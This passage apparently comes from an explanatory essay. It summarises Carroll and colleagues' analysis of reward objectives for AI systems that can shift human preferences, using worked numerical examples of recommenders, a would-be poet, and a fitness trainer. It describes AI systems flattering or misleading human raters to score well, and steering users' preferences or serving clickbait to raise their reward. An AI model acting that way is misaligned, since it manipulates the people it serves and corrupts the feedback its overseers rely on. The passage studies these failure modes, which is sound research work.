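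A policy trained once on an outdated reward most closely matches the initial objective, while dynamic regret uses the real-time objective, and the two can conflict badly. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10. A system can therefore change a person's later preferences even if it ignores them.

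Standard training on human feedback resembles the final objective, because people judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore score well. Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait may be worthwhile only for a system that looks one step ahead, since it later erodes trust in the site. But a longer horizon gives slower forms of influence time to raise the score.

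Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also argue that the choice among them can't be made on mathematics alone. Replacing Bob with Diana, who dislikes her AI trainer's nudges when tired but welcomes them once she is exercising, leaves the numbers the same, yet many people would now approve of the influence. Including the cognitive state in an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't help, because the designer still has to decide whose reward to use for scoring each step. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

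### The case for and against current preferences

The person living through a moment has a strong claim to judge it. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as new information, and a system that keeps serving their old wishes would override them. If the system does not influence people's preferences, the dynamic comparator, which uses the preferences they hold at each moment, is a natural choice.

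Someone committed to current preferences could accept the result in Bob's case because, if the numbers are right, his total reward is higher after the change. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires adding up scores from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale. The original Bob could prevent the conversion by rating it even lower, but the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

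They also give an example in which the real-time objective favors influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. The person at first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Under the real-time objective, ten steps of inaction score 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping scores 185.

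Policy regret has the same flaw. Constant influence would earn 180 in this example, so a system that did nothing would have a policy regret of 130. Dynamic regret is the better measure here because each act of influence adds 5 to it. It failed in the recommender example because the influence there changed which action was best.

Human comparisons can't resolve this, because they don't determine the absolute level of each reward function. Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced person's ratings would leave every comparison between actions the same but remove the whole gain from influence. A developer with only comparison data therefore can't tell whether a system has made people more satisfied or only changed what they choose.

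A developer can limit the policy's influence on preferences instead of choosing one version of the person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue for regulating how AI systems shape people's preferences over time. The KL penalty is a crude way to do this if $\kappa$ is known. With $\kappa = 0.4$, a penalty strength of 1 keeps the policy's own effect on any reward below 0.1. But this limit would restrict a tutor as much as a manipulative recommender, so the developer still has to judge which changes people would welcome.
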